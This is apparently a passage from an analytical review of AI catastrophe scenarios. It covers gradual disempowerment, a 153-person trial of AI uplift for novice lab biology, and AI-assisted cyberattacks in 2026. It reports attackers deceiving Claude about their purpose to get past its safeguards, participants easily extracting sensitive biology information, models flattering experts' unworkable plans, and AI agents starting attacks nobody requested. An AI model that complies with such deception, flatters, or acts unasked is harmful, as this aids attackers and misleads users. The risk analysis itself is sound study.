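Some critics think the slow scenario is weak unless it involves this variant or misaligned AI. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that competition can weaken people's position without AI systems deliberately seeking power, but argues that these paths still depend on misaligned AI and are much less worrying than paths where AI does seek power. For example, shareholders want to keep their wealth and control, so AI systems that really do what shareholders want should warn them before they sign either away. Some humans would then stay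 in charge, although perhaps very few.

Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument that owning capital is not enough to keep power, since England's landed aristocrats started the industrial revolution with most of the advantages and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Because those entrepreneurs were also human, the example shows that one group of people can lose its position to another. That is a real danger for most people, but it doesn't show that humanity as a whole can lose control to systems that obey their owners.

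### Why the losses might become permanent

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and have no realistic means of regaining it. A tax office that lets software assess every return has delegated the work, but its managers remain in control if they can overrule the software, change supplier and hire people who know how to do assessments. If the last trained assessors retired ten years ago, the office could not restore human decisions even if a court ordered it to.

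*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) makes the most detailed case against the claim that this loss of influence would be permanent. Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues model only feedback that makes matters worse, and depict a public that loses everything without resisting. Technological upheaval has usually provoked organised resistance. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. A loss of influence in the United States also need not spread worldwide, because countries differ: the European Union has strong traditions of worker protection, and China's government tightly controls its companies.

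The criticism is right about the papers' emphasis but slightly unfair on the details. Kasirzadeh allows for local recoveries and mentions a point at which stabilising feedback can no longer contain the damage. Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest, but think a state with AI surveillance and automated police could predict and suppress it. Neither paper compares the strength of the two kinds of feedback, and the conclusion depends on that comparison.

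History is less reassuring than Jedlička's examples suggest. The Luddites failed to stop the machines. Later generations of workers did win votes, shorter hours and pensions, but they did so in an economy that could not run without them. The Hollywood strike put pressure on studios because the studios needed scripts. Kulveit and colleagues claim that if AI removes the need for human workers, we can learn little from past recoveries about future ones. But for the same reason, they have no historical evidence for their own conclusion, because no society has ever functioned without needing most of its people.

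Voters, courts and unions would therefore have to act while they still had leverage. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, answers the disempowerment argument by saying that people will retain the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. That is true early in the process, when it matters most, but as a claim about later stages it assumes what is in dispute, namely that votes will still be effective. Jedlička offers a better reason for hope. People can react to what they expect, so fear of losing influence could produce laws and protest movements long before the loss occurs, and so prevent it. He concedes that suppressed revolts may strengthen the existing order and that some countries could still end up where Kulveit and colleagues fear.

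The argument also depends on whether competition punishes restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum examine a similar claim about states racing to build human-level AI. In the usual model, each side scores 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. Each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject these payoffs because racing also endangers the racer, and argue that cooperation is in each side's own interest. This could apply to a government tempted to automate its army, since its leaders might lose control of the automated army. It applies much less to an ordinary company, which keeps the savings from replacing its staff while everyone shares the loss of political influence. Companies would probably need a common rule to hold back, and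 Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and countries to try to evade any rule that costs them a lot.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that people's losses of influence would reinforce each other until they became permanent. Each part of this claim has real precedents, such as corporate lobbying and oil states that are unresponsive to their citizens, but nobody has shown that the parts would combine strongly enough to defeat any attempt to correct them.

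### What would count for or against it

Neither paper specifies how much influence people must lose before recovery becomes impossible. Kasirzadeh leaves setting thresholds to other work and calls early warning signs an open question. Kulveit and colleagues list tipping points among the things researchers still need to find. A sceptic can object that, without a threshold, no observation would refute the argument. Both poverty and prosperity would confirm it, since Kulveit and colleagues warn that economic growth could mask the loss of power, and successful resistance could be explained as a temporary recovery.

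Kasirzadeh responds to a related complaint, that the accumulative model is too complex to be useful, by arguing that complexity is a reason to monitor society more closely and to simulate how disruptions interact. Kulveit and colleagues add that there is no outside reference point for how well an economy or a state serves people, which makes any scale hard to calibrate. These are fair explanations of why thresholds are missing, and people can reasonably prepare for a danger before they know where its thresholds are. But the argument can't yet support a probability or a date, so it should count as a warning about a mechanism rather than a forecast.

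The slow scenario could still yield predictions that might turn out to be wrong. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking labour's share of the economy, major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and how much democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes. The table turns these into possible tests and adds two more, on public spending and on whether officials can still reverse automation.

| What to measure | Would support the argument | Would count against it |
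|---|---|---|
| Wages as a share of national income | A long fall in many countries as AI use spreads | A stable share despite widespread use of capable AI |
| Public spending where wage taxes shrink | Cuts to schools and health care that most voters oppose | Steady spending after the tax base has changed |
| Company decisions that no person reviews | Firms that keep human review lose business and abandon it | Firms with human review stay competitive |
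| Agreement between majority opinion and new laws | A decline that is steepest in the most automated states | No decline, or one unrelated to automation |
| Attempts to reverse automation | Officials try to restore human control and cannot | Officials restore it and services continue |

The claim that one loss leads to the next would gain support if wage taxes shrank first, governments then became less responsive, and later attempts at reform failed more often. A fall in wages alone would not be enough evidence, because households could live on dividends or public payments and still control their governments. Researchers could look for the full sequence by comparing countries that automate at different speeds. They could also ask a public agency now to work without its AI systems for a week, and record which decisions its staff can no longer make.

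## The pandemic scenario and a laboratory trial

Unlike the slow scenario, the pandemic scenario requires someone who intends harm. That person uses AI to help make a dangerous pathogen and releases it, and perhaps millions of people die. Researchers have tested one step of this scenario, laboratory work by beginners, in a large randomised trial.

### Skill and the wish to kill

The best-known version of the argument comes from Dario Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). Amodei, who runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argues that killing on a huge scale takes ability and motive, and that few people have both. Anyone able to release a plague today probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career and a disciplined personality, and therefore a lot to lose. A disturbed loner may want to kill thousands of people but can't do the biology. Amodei fears that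 AI will give the loner the virologist's skill. Over weeks or months, the model would answer questions and correct mistakes until a person of average ability had got through the whole process, much as technical support helps someone with a difficult computer problem.

A rough calculation illustrates Amodei's worry. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that the United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences a year, which comes to about 300,000 over thirty years. If, for illustration, one person in a million would release a plague if they could, we would expect 0.3 such people among those biologists, and fewer if Amodei is right about careers and temperament. We would expect 260 among the roughly 260 million American adults. A tool that gave all of them the biologists' skill would multiply the number of people both able and willing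 to release a plague by almost 900, even if nobody's intentions changed.

A few skilled people have killed anyway. Amodei mentions Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber; Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher who seems to have been behind the anthrax letters of 2001; and Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that killed 14 people with sarin nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. None of them used a contagious agent, which Amodei attributes to a lack of ability. Transformer draws a more reassuring lesson from the same history. The anthrax letters killed five people and are still the deadliest biological attack in modern American history, although far more people have the relevant training now than in 2001. That is good evidence that skill alone seldom leads to an attack. It is much weaker evidence of how many unskilled people would attack if they could, and Amodei's argument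 depends on that number.

Amodei's remedy begins with safeguards such as Anthropic's classifier, a separate program that detects and blocks answers about biological weapons. For some models, it makes up close to 5% of running costs. Amodei points out that nothing requires companies to keep such filters, so a competitor could save money by dropping them. Anthropic would also benefit from a rule that made its rivals bear the same cost, so his claims need support from outside the company.

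In general terms, an attacker would have to:

1. get help from a model whose safeguards are missing or ineffective;
2. want to cause mass death, and go on wanting it for months;
3. find materials, equipment and a place to work without attracting attention;
4. produce a pathogen that is both viable and dangerous;
5. release it in a way that infects people;
6. start an outbreak that spreads faster than health authorities can contain it.

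Nearly all the experiments concern the knowledge and laboratory skill behind the fourth step.

### 153 beginners in a laboratory

Until 2026 there was little evidence about whether AI helps beginners with physical laboratory work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two earlier laboratory experiments, with eight and ten participants, which were too small to detect a moderate effect. Active Site, a research non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, then ran a much bigger one, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Between June and August 2025, 153 people spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Nobody had more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques, but most were undergraduates and half came from biological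 subjects, so they were not new to science.

The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to a group that could use the internet but no AI, and 77 to a group that could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, running without safety classifiers. The trial therefore measured how much the models could help, but did not test whether their safeguards would have prevented that help. Participants had four hours of training in using language models and the necessary safety training, but no instruction in the techniques. They received a list of goals and had to work out the methods and materials without help from other people. The scientists who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

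Participants attempted three core tasks that represented making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus that cannot reproduce by itself. The main outcome, registered in advance, was the share of participants who completed all three.

| Task | With AI and internet | With internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
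| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

With AI, 4 of 77 people completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 without it. None of the differences in the table is statistically significant, although the one for growing cells comes close. The AI group did get further through the tasks. When Hong and colleagues divided the work after the first task into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Participants with AI also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

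The results surprised both forecasters and subject experts. The Forecasting Research Institute had asked 77 people to predict them beforehand: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report median predictions of 27% completion with AI and 12% without. The virologists' predictions were the least accurate, at 40% with AI and 30% without.

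### Why nine completions settle so little

The trial does not show that AI made no difference, because only nine people completed the core tasks. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that with numbers this small, one or two lucky participants can change the result. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead, at 7.8% against 6.6%.

If AI doubled a beginner's chance of success from 4% to 8%, we would expect about six completions with AI and three without in groups of this size. Even then, the internet-only group would come out ahead by chance in roughly one trial in ten. In the formal analysis, the observed success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval, the range of true ratios reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 0.24 to 2.62. AI could therefore have cut the success rate by about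 three-quarters or more than doubled it.

The researchers chose the group sizes assuming that about 19% of participants would succeed without AI and 40% with it. Actual success rates were lower, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that allows for differences in task difficulty and individual ability. For a typical task of this kind, the model's best estimate is that AI multiplies the success rate by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit matches the one for the core tasks by coincidence.) Under the same model, the probability that AI helps at all is 86%. This is the most informative single figure from the trial, but the researchers designed the analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and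 it assumes that success at easy tasks helps predict success at hard ones.

Amodei writes that, by Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025, models were perhaps "doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. A doubling is well within the trial's interval, and a tripling is just outside it. Anthropic's measurements and the trial's results are not quite comparable, because Anthropic's figure of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 comes from a test of written plans rather than laboratory work. Still, the trial is much stronger evidence against claims of a huge effect on beginners than against Amodei's claim.

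The artificial conditions could bias the result in either direction. Participants got a laboratory, materials and legal permission, which an attacker would have to arrange in secret, and they never had to join the tasks into one continuous project. But they had only eight weeks, could not study at home, and received an hourly wage whether or not they succeeded. A determined attacker might work for a year and ask strangers for advice under a pretext.

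### Four times as accurate at a computer

A second study from February 2026 seems to show the opposite. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the eight problem sets had scores from experts who had worked without AI, and the novices with AI beat the experts on three of them. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from them.

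The study is weaker than it looks in some respects. Ten people without a scientific background answered most of the written questions, each switching between working with AI and without it. The other 47 had technical training and mostly did one programming problem each. Everyone knew whether they had AI, which could have affected how hard they tried. The multiple also sounds more impressive than the scores behind it: the blog post *Novice Uplift?* puts them at about 5% without AI and 17% with it. (The 4.16 comes from a statistical model, so it is not simply one score divided by the other.)

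These scores partly explain the gap between the two studies. A participant who gets 17% of very hard questions right has improved a great deal but is still usually wrong, and someone building a virus has to get nearly every decision right. The choice of models cannot explain it, since both studies used much the same ones, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

Another part of the explanation is that novices used the models badly. Zhang and colleagues found that the models often scored higher alone than when novices used them. On one test of practical problems in virology, experts scored 22% on average and novices with AI 28%, while recent models working alone scored between 55% and 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. In the laboratory, 40% of the AI group never showed a model a photograph of their work. However, those who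 used AI more did no better at growing cells than those who used it less, so practice alone may not solve the problem.

### Clumsy hands or bad advice?

The usual explanation for the gap is tacit knowledge, meaning skills that people learn through experience and find hard to write down, such as handling tiny volumes of liquid or recognizing unhealthy cells. Participants in both of Active Site's groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which makes sense if they needed to watch somebody do the work.

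Sceptics think the need for hands-on skill protects us. Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI argues that a model can supply knowledge but not muscle memory. In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera adds that biological materials spoil and that every machine has its quirks. Someone working in secret also lacks the help available in an ordinary laboratory, where a colleague notices when something looks wrong and a technician comes to repair the equipment.

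SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic risks, thinks people put too much trust in this barrier. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, object that the term "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills of very different difficulty. By their estimate, a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with a supervisor and weeks without one, while diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They argue that the simplest forms of misuse need mainly the basic skills, and note that about 7,500 students, including some still at school, take part in an international genetic engineering competition each year. Those students generally have teachers and well-stocked laboratories, so they are a poor model for someone working alone in a garage.

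The trial gives some support to each side. Experts had expected growing human cells to depend heavily on tacit skill, yet more than half of the beginners managed it with only the internet. Nearly nine out of ten of them failed to produce the virus.

A later analysis suggests that bad advice also held participants back. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues at SecureBio and the think tank RAND reviewed the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks. They focused on a part of the DNA task that needs no manual skill, in which participants chose pieces of DNA from a list and a method for joining them. The original analysis counted 56 people as having chosen correctly, but only 12 of them (21%) went on to succeed, so most seemed to have failed in the hands-on lab work.

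The notebooks, however, showed that many participants had asked for several pieces, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had used a combination and a method that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. That is 41%, about twice the rate that the original count implied. The models had often given wrong advice when participants were choosing what to use. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle badly worded questions better.

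Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the 41% is an upper estimate, because the people who chose badly might have failed at the bench anyway. Better advice on this one task would also have had a limited effect on the main result. Only 18% of the AI group produced the virus, so even if everyone in the group had assembled the DNA correctly, no more than 18% could have completed the core tasks, unless the time they saved had also helped them produce the virus. Still, 18% would have been almost three times the rate of the internet-only group. The analysis makes it unsafe to assume that beginners would do as badly with newer models.

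### Newer models and trained scientists

Active Site scheduled a follow-up trial for later in 2026, and in November Rodriguez and colleagues still wrote that future studies might find greater uplift. After seeing the first results, the forecasters predicted that 7% of the AI group would complete the core tasks in a repeat with 2026 models, rising to only 11% in 2030. Parry and colleagues note that scores on AI benchmarks have recently risen faster than most forecasters expected, so these predictions could be too low.

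AI may also reduce the need for hands-on laboratory skill. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports that AI agents did better than the median expert at a laboratory automation task, and that earlier AI systems had planned and carried out physical experiments by themselves. An attacker would still need access to an automated laboratory, whose owners might notice what the attacker was making.

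There is less evidence on trained people than on beginners, although trained people may be the greater danger. The review suggests that scientists from neighbouring fields could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, while specialists would mainly gain speed and help with troubleshooting. People with laboratory experience are also better able to recognise a wrong answer. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has interviewed veterans of Cold War weapons programmes, told Hindustan Times that users who need a model's help won't know when its advice is bad. Her point applies most strongly to novices.

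Anthropic has tested how well experts plan experiments with its models, but not how well they carry them out. Scientists with doctorates who had help from its Mythos and Opus models wrote better plans for difficult virology experiments, and wrote them much faster, than colleagues who had only the internet, but every one of these plans contained a critical error that would have made the experiment fail. Anthropic's evaluators also found that when an expert proposed an unworkable idea, the model often elaborated on it encouragingly. Joe Torres, a senior author of the Active Site trial, says that researchers still lack good data on whether people with laboratory experience or people who are very good at using the models gain more from AI.

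Luca Righetti, the trial's other senior author, explains in an essay for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, why such data take so long to produce. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and developers released four new frontier models while it was running. Righetti would like to see such trials about twice a year. He thinks studies of expert teams will be substantially harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and there is no simple measure of success for new research.

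### Seven steps at even odds

Olvera also objects that the chances of successive steps multiply. If an attack has seven steps and each has a 50% chance of working, the chance that all seven work is 1 in 128, or about 0.8%. AI helps with research and planning but much less with physical work, so Olvera concludes that an unskilled person's chances would remain extremely low.

That may well be true of any one person, but a small chance can still grow. If AI raised the odds of success at three of the seven steps from 50% to 80%, the chance of completing all seven would be about 3.2%, roughly four times the original chance. The number of people who try also matters. If 100 people make independent attempts at the original odds, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (127/128)^100, or about 54%.

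| Number of attempts | All seven steps at 50% | Three steps raised to 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 3.2% |
| 10 | 7.5% | 28% |
| 100 | 54% | 96% |

Nobody has measured the odds of each step, so the table shows only how the argument works. The result also depends on the assumptions, such as how many times people try each step. If they can try each one three times, the chance of success at each step rises from 50% to 87.5%, and the chance of completing all seven rises from 0.8% to 39%. Repetition costs money, though, and gives neighbours, suppliers and police more time to notice.

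The steps also depend on one another. Multiplying the internet-only group's success rates for the three core tasks gives about 1.2%, but 6.6% of the group completed all three. People who did well at one task tended to do well at the others, and participants had to grow cells before they could produce the virus. Multiplying average success rates can therefore badly underestimate the chance that somebody completes every step. Different people's attempts may also be linked. A hundred people who follow the same wrong advice from the same model could all fail, and a better model could improve all their chances at once.

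Much then depends on how many people would seriously try. Amodei considers the best objection to his argument to be that few would. A biological attack might infect the attacker, it cannot easily single out particular victims, and it doesn't suit the military fantasies of many violent people. Most disturbed people may also lack the patience for months of careful work, even with an AI's guidance. He replies that terrorists with a cause can be very patient, as the hijackers of 11 September 2001 were, and that the motive "only has to materialize once". This reply is too quick, because one motivated person with a 0.8% chance of success would almost certainly fail. The argument needs either many serious attempts or a much higher chance of success.

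AI could affect both. RAND (2026) says AI is lowering motivational barriers to biological attacks as well as technical and operational ones, and it seems plausible that more people would start a project that looked achievable. But there is no good estimate of the number of serious attempts, either now or with better AI. At one attempt every ten years, a hundred attempts would take a thousand years.

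### From a laboratory to a pandemic

Laboratory work is a weak point in the argument that AI could help an untrained person start a pandemic, because the only large trial found no significant improvement in completing that work with AI. The trial tested 2025 models, and a repeat with newer ones could overturn the result. A trained biologist can already do much of what the participants struggled with. For a trained attacker, the doubts are how much AI would help in a real laboratory, which nobody has properly tested, and how many trained people want to kill at random. RAND expects that cutting off materials and information could stop a lone individual with few resources, but thinks a well-funded group would be harder to stop.

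Completing the trial's core tasks is also much easier than starting a pandemic. The virus was simpler than influenza and could not spread. A real attacker would have to produce something dangerous, know that it was dangerous, and keep it viable until its release. Knowing that it is dangerous can require repeated testing, according to Olvera. Aum Shinrikyo had skilled members but still failed at the release. It let liquid sarin leak from punctured bags, when spraying it could have killed hundreds of people or more. Jasper Götting, a researcher at SecureBio, told Transformer that this operational side is less well understood than the laboratory side. AI is already good at some kinds of logistics, so it might help with operations too.

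A contagious pathogen would need a less elaborate release than a gas, because infected people would carry it further. Amodei argues that this favours the attacker, since a disease spreads by itself while vaccination and treatment must be organised for millions of people. Although COVID-19 doesn't settle whether a virus could kill everybody, it leaves little doubt that one can kill millions once it is spreading. The last step of the scenario therefore has better support than the ones just before it.

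The forecasters also seemed to see laboratory skill as only one obstacle among several. They estimated the probability that a human-caused outbreak, deliberate or accidental, would cause at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage in 2028. Their median was 0.3% before they knew the trial's results and 0.2% afterwards. When asked to imagine a future trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, they raised it to 0.7%, roughly double their initial estimate, even though AI made success in the laboratory five times as likely. These forecasts are opinions, and they varied enormously. In the first survey, the middle half ranged from 0.005% to 1%.

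The weakest step, for beginners and experts alike, is therefore the one from laboratory skill to a working pathogen released among people. Hindustan Times reports that no public experiment has shown whether AI can help anyone make a real disease-causing virus or bacterium, or keep up production long enough to use it as a weapon. Running that experiment would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention, because it would involve making the components of a biological weapon. Researchers can still repeat the harmless version with newer models and with trained biologists, which would at least show whether the first obstacle remains.

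## The cyberattack scenario and the attacks of 2026

A cyberattack requires no laboratory, so it avoids most of the physical obstacles in the pandemic scenario. The early steps of the cyberattack scenario are also easier to check, because criminals and governments already use AI to attack computer networks. The later steps, in which people die, are much harder to test.

### From cheap attacks to failing services

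Attackers used to need a lot of skilled labour to find a weak point in a network, get in, and work out which computers were worth stealing from or disabling. AI agents can now do much of this for the price of the computing time, and one person can direct many of them at once. The argument is that attacks therefore become cheaper, faster and more numerous, while defenders can't speed up as much because they have to repair systems that people are using. Sooner or later attackers reach the computers behind electricity, water, health care or payments. Hospitals need power, power companies need telephones, and fuel suppliers need customers who can pay, so one failure leads to others, and many people die if enough services fail for long enough.

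In September 2026, Amodei warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies put more work into safeguards (Veiga 2026, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*). He spoke of billions of dollars in damage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk*, which adds that attacks on power grids or water systems could also cost lives. Some experts find a takeover of the whole internet far-fetched because it is so fragmented. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne who also sits on an OpenAI risk council, dismisses doomsday scenarios in general as science fiction that helps AI companies recruit. Recruiting may be why companies repeat these scenarios, but that isn't evidence about whether a power grid would survive a determined attack.

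There is strong evidence that the models are capable enough for the early steps. Eastern Eye's *3 steps businesses must take to avoid AI cyberattacks* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, estimated that the models' ability to carry out cyberattacks was doubling about every four months. The institute then built a harder test, a simulated company network with good security and no deliberately planted way in. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against cyber misuse, and the test did not show whether the models could evade a capable security team. Still, the UK's National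 Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) noted that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one.

### What the attack figures count

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that somebody was using Claude to break into organisations. Knutsson reports in *Chinese hackers turned AI tools into an automated attack machine* that the attackers targeted about 30, including technology firms, banks, chemical manufacturers and government bodies, and got into a small number. They had deceived Claude about the purpose of the work. Anthropic's investigators estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, although it sometimes invented passwords or mistook public data for secrets.

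AI's involvement in this campaign is nearly certain, because Anthropic ran the model and could see what it did. The attackers' identity is less certain. Anthropic said they were very likely a Chinese state-sponsored group, as Veiga notes. The 80 to 90% figure is the share of the work Claude did, not the marginal risk. A well-staffed state group could probably have attacked the same 30 organisations without AI, but more slowly.

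By the following autumn, attackers no longer had to build such a system. In July 2026 a programmer published ARTEX, a free tool that directs third-party AI models to test a network's security, and criminals and spies soon adopted it. The FBI's notice of 13 November is the firmest official evidence about AI's role, because it draws on an analysis of attacker-controlled copies of ARTEX. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) reports that these copies ran mostly on cheap Chinese models, above all DeepSeek's. In some intrusions, attackers gained privileged access less than three hours after first contact, but International Business Times Australia's *FBI Sounds Alarm as Artex AI Hacking Tool Breaches Networks* (2026) stresses that these were the fastest cases, not the average.

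Most ARTEX attacks seem to fail. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026) describes one campaign that targeted more than 2,250 customers of the software company ConnectWise and compromised at least 162, or about 7%. A Chinese espionage group targeted more than 200 organisations and got into at least nine. But when attempts take little effort, attackers can make up for a low success rate by making more of them. A gang that attacks ten times as many targets at half the success rate still breaks into five times as many.

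The NCSC announced on 24 November that it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* (2026), organisations in several sectors reported such attacks, and some lost services or found intruders in their systems. The NCSC identified the type of tool but did not say how many attacks there were, so the rise could be ten more incidents or a thousand more.

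The NCSC's annual figures are more precise, but they end too early. In the year to August 2026 it gave support in 337 incidents and classed 80 as nationally significant, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* (2026). A year earlier it handled 429 and classed nearly half that way, according to TechRepublic's *‘A Call to Arms’ as UK Faces 50% Surge in Major Cyberattacks* (2025). If the NCSC counted the same way in both years, serious incidents fell by more than half while models were rapidly getting better at hacking. The next annual review should be a much better test because it will include the autumn of 2026.

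Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of data breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month from April to June, according to *Double Trouble*, an article on Nippon.com. El Balad's *تصاعد في الهجمات السيبرانية يطال بيانات شخصية لنحو 260 مليون شخص* (2026) gives 303 for the whole of September, which means the daily rate rose from about 10 reports in September to about 52 in October.

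The way breaches are reported could exaggerate the jump. Companies must report within days of discovering a breach, so the figures show when companies noticed attacks, which can be long after they happened. One break-in at a cloud provider can also produce reports from many of its customers. A separate count by a Japanese research institute, cited in TRT Haber's summary of a *Financial Times* report, found 193 incidents in October, 138% more than in September. Both counts show a steep rise, but the second is much smaller. Neither establishes that AI caused the rise, and "Double Trouble" says only that many of the breaches "are thought to be" the work of people using AI.

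The FBI's warning of 5 December is the least informative of these sources. The bureau said that hackers have used AI since at least October against several critical infrastructure sectors around the world, including government and law enforcement, but it named neither the agencies nor the culprits (Skinner 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). Shuvrajit, in *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets*, connects the warning with recent break-ins at an unclassified CIA system, an FBI crime database and the Agriculture Department. Officials reportedly suspect hackers linked to China who used ARTEX, but US agencies have not confirmed this publicly, and China denies it.

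Investigators have found that attackers used AI in particular campaigns, but its share of the overall rise in attacks is inferred from timing, much like its effect on young people's jobs. The inference is stronger for cyberattacks because of the direct evidence from those campaigns. In 2026, AI agents also began some attacks that nobody had asked for, and these matter more for the takeover scenario.

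### The PHP flaws

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. The foundation that maintains it has one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding likely led to the recent PHP security* (2026). In 2024 a developer noticed signs of a fault in how PHP behaves when it runs out of memory. Nobody had shown that an attacker could use it, and the developers couldn't agree on a fix, so the work stalled.

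According to @IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題* (2026), the security company Calif began an audit on 30 July 2026 and reported on 11 August that the fault could let a stranger run commands on a web server. OpenAI independently reported the same cause that day. The AI had help from a person at Calif, who decided where to look by drawing on a similar bug from 2004, a security consultant told ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* (2026). Even so, the AI-assisted audit took twelve days to confirm a danger that had been suspected for two years. Researchers also found a second critical flaw.

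The PHP developers prepared fixes in private and planned to publish them on 22 October. The flaws stayed secret for ten weeks, but on 20 October their reference numbers began to circulate online, and the developers brought the release forward to 14:00 UTC on the 21st. Calif then mistakenly published a video of a working attack. On the morning of the release, another security company released repaired software more than six hours early, which gave attackers a chance to study the changes before most owners could install them.

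People were already searching the internet for vulnerable servers by then. *PHP2Shell* (2026), by the web-traffic filtering company Fastly, reports that the first search with a tool named after the flaws came ten hours before the official release. The senders of about a third of this traffic labelled it as defensive, so counts of scans overstate the number of attacks. The London police, Dutch government services and parts of Wikipedia took websites offline as a precaution, so the flaws caused outages even where no attacker had got in.

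By 26 October the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had confirmed that attackers were exploiting the flaws, but nobody had reported mass exploitation. The publicly documented successful attacks were on decoy servers that researchers had deliberately made easy to attack, according to Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild*.

Real break-ins came to light soon afterwards. The security firm Dream found that attackers had examined roughly 19,000 firewalls (devices that guard the edge of a network), picked out 240 that might be vulnerable, and broken into 24 of them and one other server. *Hackers breached 25 servers, including U.S. government-linked systems* (Tom's Guide, 2026) reports that three of the 25 belonged to an organisation affiliated with the US government. The attackers had AI tools, but it is unclear what they used them for. About three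 weeks after the fixes came out, ITPro reported millions of attempted attacks but only a few confirmed break-ins.

This outcome is far better than many people feared, given that the flaws had exposed more than 50 million servers. That is partly because an attack that works in a demonstration is much harder to carry out on a real server, which has its own settings and protections. The count of victims may still rise, because companies often take weeks or months to confirm a break-in. Infosecurity Magazine's *Patching PHP2Shell Was the Easy Part* adds that patching a server doesn't stop attackers from using passwords they have already stolen.

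### Why repair time decides who gains

The same AI-assisted discovery helped defenders first and attackers later. From August to October, defenders knew about the flaws and most attackers apparently did not, though some may have, since Amazon recorded attempts to exploit them four days before the release. Once the fixes were public, anyone could compare the old code with the new to find the flaws. After that, a server was safe only if its owner installed the fix before an attacker reached it.

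A calculation with invented numbers shows how much speed matters. Suppose a million servers have a flaw, and their owners repair half of the remaining ones either every week or every day. The table gives the number still unrepaired when attackers first have a working attack.

| Time attackers need | Half repaired each week | Half repaired each day |
|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 62,500 | 0 |
| 1 week | 500,000 | about 7,800 |
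| 1 day | about 906,000 | 500,000 |

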